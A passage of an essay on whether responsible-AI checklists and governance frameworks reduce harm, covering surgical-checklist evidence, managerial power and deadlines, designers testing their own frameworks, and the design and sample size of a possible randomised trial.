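Critics think checklists can make an organisation look careful without making it careful. In several studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, some developers also feared that lack of time and staff was turning their own ethics work into box-ticking. Kuehnert and colleagues warn that an untested tool can give false assurance, which may be worse than having no tool if it leads managers to stop asking questions.

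Defenders of checklists can point to developers who used them thoughtfully. Deng and colleagues cite research in which data scientists and product managers rewrote the items of a fairness checklist to suit their projects. In another study, designers said that a Google guidebook had made them aware of risks to customers that they had overlooked. These accounts are self-reported, but they at least suggest that a checklist can influence the work as well as document it.

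Surgery offers better evidence because hospitals count deaths. In 2009 researchers reported that deaths after surgery had fallen from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients when eight hospitals around the world introduced a safety checklist. But when hospitals in Ontario had to adopt surgical checklists, a study of 101 of them found only a small fall, from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could have been chance. The hospitals in the first study had volunteered and received support. Ontario's death rate was also lower to begin with, which left less room for improvement. A company that adopts another's AI checklist therefore can't assume it will get the same results.

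### Power and deadlines

A developer who finds a serious problem may lack the authority to stop the project. More than 120 of the 161 studies in Deng and colleagues' review mention that companies often give responsible AI less priority than other development work. Responsible AI teams are short of staff, and some members feel that their jobs are insecure. Senior managers often resist their advice when it would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups that are struggling to survive find it especially hard to make time for this work.

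These figures are counts of studies that mention a problem, not of companies that have it. Five of the nine reviewers also work at Microsoft Research, so they have a professional interest in the subject. But many different teams reported the same finding between 2019 and 2025, and they are unlikely to have all interviewed unusually frustrated people.

One reply is that frameworks can give staff more power. A manager can dismiss a developer's opinion that the fraud model seems unfair, but would have to break a rule to release the model if it had failed a written condition for release. Regulation strengthens this argument, since people in several studies used the risk of breaking the law to persuade their companies to pay for responsible AI work. Some researchers also want staff to have a safe way to report problems outside the company when managers ignore them.

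Frameworks work better when they give someone the power to refuse approval. A checklist that ends with advice to the product manager leaves the decision with the person who has promised a launch date. A benefits office, for example, could let its tester withhold approval and require the head of benefits to overrule the tester in writing. The head could still release the model, but would have to answer for the decision.

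Deadlines also limit how thorough the work is. Deng and colleagues describe teams that checked systems for bias only superficially because the product schedule left no time for more. Supporters of responsible AI often tell managers that it will pay for itself through customers' trust and lower legal risk. This argument can win a budget, but it gives managers no reason to deal with harms that customers and courts will never notice, such as an honest claimant's month of worry. In some companies, work on explaining AI systems gained support once customers asked for it.

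Companies sometimes accept a delay, as Anthropic did when it postponed training its next model. But its chief executive made that decision, and it is a harder test of a framework when a junior employee uses it to challenge a release that the chief executive wants.

### Frameworks tested by the people who propose them

Many evaluations come from a framework's own designers. Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues (2022), in *Putting AI Ethics into Practice*, proposed a model of AI governance that they had developed with industry partners and tested with one large Finnish financial company. Zhou and Chen (2025), in *E-LENS*, presented a method for showing that an AI system meets its users' ethical requirements, then applied it themselves to a program that shortlists job applicants. They said this case study showed that their approach was effective. The case study can show that the method can work,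 but its designers know exactly how to use it and have a strong incentive to persist when it is awkward.

Funding and employment can create similar ties. AstraZeneca paid for Mökander's doctoral studentship, but the university administered it, and he and Floridi describe the research as academically independent. A companion paper, *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance* (2024), lists three of the company's employees as authors.

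These ties exist partly because companies seldom let outsiders attend their meetings. Designers are also the natural people to run the first test of a new method, just as drug companies test their own drugs. But a drug company normally has to register a trial in advance and show its results to a regulator, whereas a framework's designers can choose the case, the measure of success and whether to publish. Industry ties do not always produce flattering results. Berman and colleagues' review criticised tools that came mostly from industry, although everyone who worked on it was affiliated with an industry research institution.

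### A trial that could settle the question

Studies that count the people harmed with and without a framework are hard to find. Amsterdam counted the applicants its welfare model wrongly flagged, but it could not compare itself with an otherwise identical city that had ignored the recommended practices. A randomised trial would provide that comparison.

Researchers could recruit several hundred teams about to start AI projects, randomly assign half to follow a framework, and let the others work as usual. They would then compare how many projects each group stopped or substantially altered before release. A framework that stopped every project would score best on that measure, so reviewers who did not know which teams had used the framework would also have to judge whether each project deserved to go ahead. Researchers would also count the harm done by the systems that reached the public,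 for example by checking how many honest claimants each fraud model flagged.

The trial would have to be large. Suppose teams normally stop or substantially alter 10% of their projects, and the framework raises this to 20%. Researchers would need about 400 projects to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the framework raised the figure to 30%, about 125 projects would be enough.

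Teams in the same department also share managers and lawyers, so teams without the framework might learn about it from teams that use it. Researchers could prevent this by assigning whole departments to one group or the other, but projects within a department tend to turn out alike, so each one provides less information. With five projects in each department and a correlation of 0.1 between their outcomes, the trial would need about 560 projects in 112 departments. Few organisations have that many, so several governments or companies would have to take part.

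Berman and colleagues identify further obstacles. Researchers have not agreed on how to measure a better development process or what would make a suitable comparison group. Most large companies already use some kind of framework, so a trial would compare a new one with a mixture of old ones. Tools and working methods also change during a study. Researchers can't exempt the comparison group from legal duties, and companies may not want outsiders to learn which projects they abandoned. Harm can take years to appear, as it did in the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal.

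Smaller experiments could avoid some of these problems. A company that needs a year to introduce a framework could randomly choose which departments start first, then compare them with those still waiting. Every department would still get the framework. Researchers could also give teams a realistic project file with a hidden flaw, such as training data from a single district, and count how many teams refused to continue. This would test decisions more directly than a survey, although participants might be more willing to stop an imaginary project than their own.

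New York could learn something similar about its hiring law by inspecting a random sample of employers instead of waiting for complaints. Inspectors with access to the software and hiring records could find out how many employers without a published audit should have had one.
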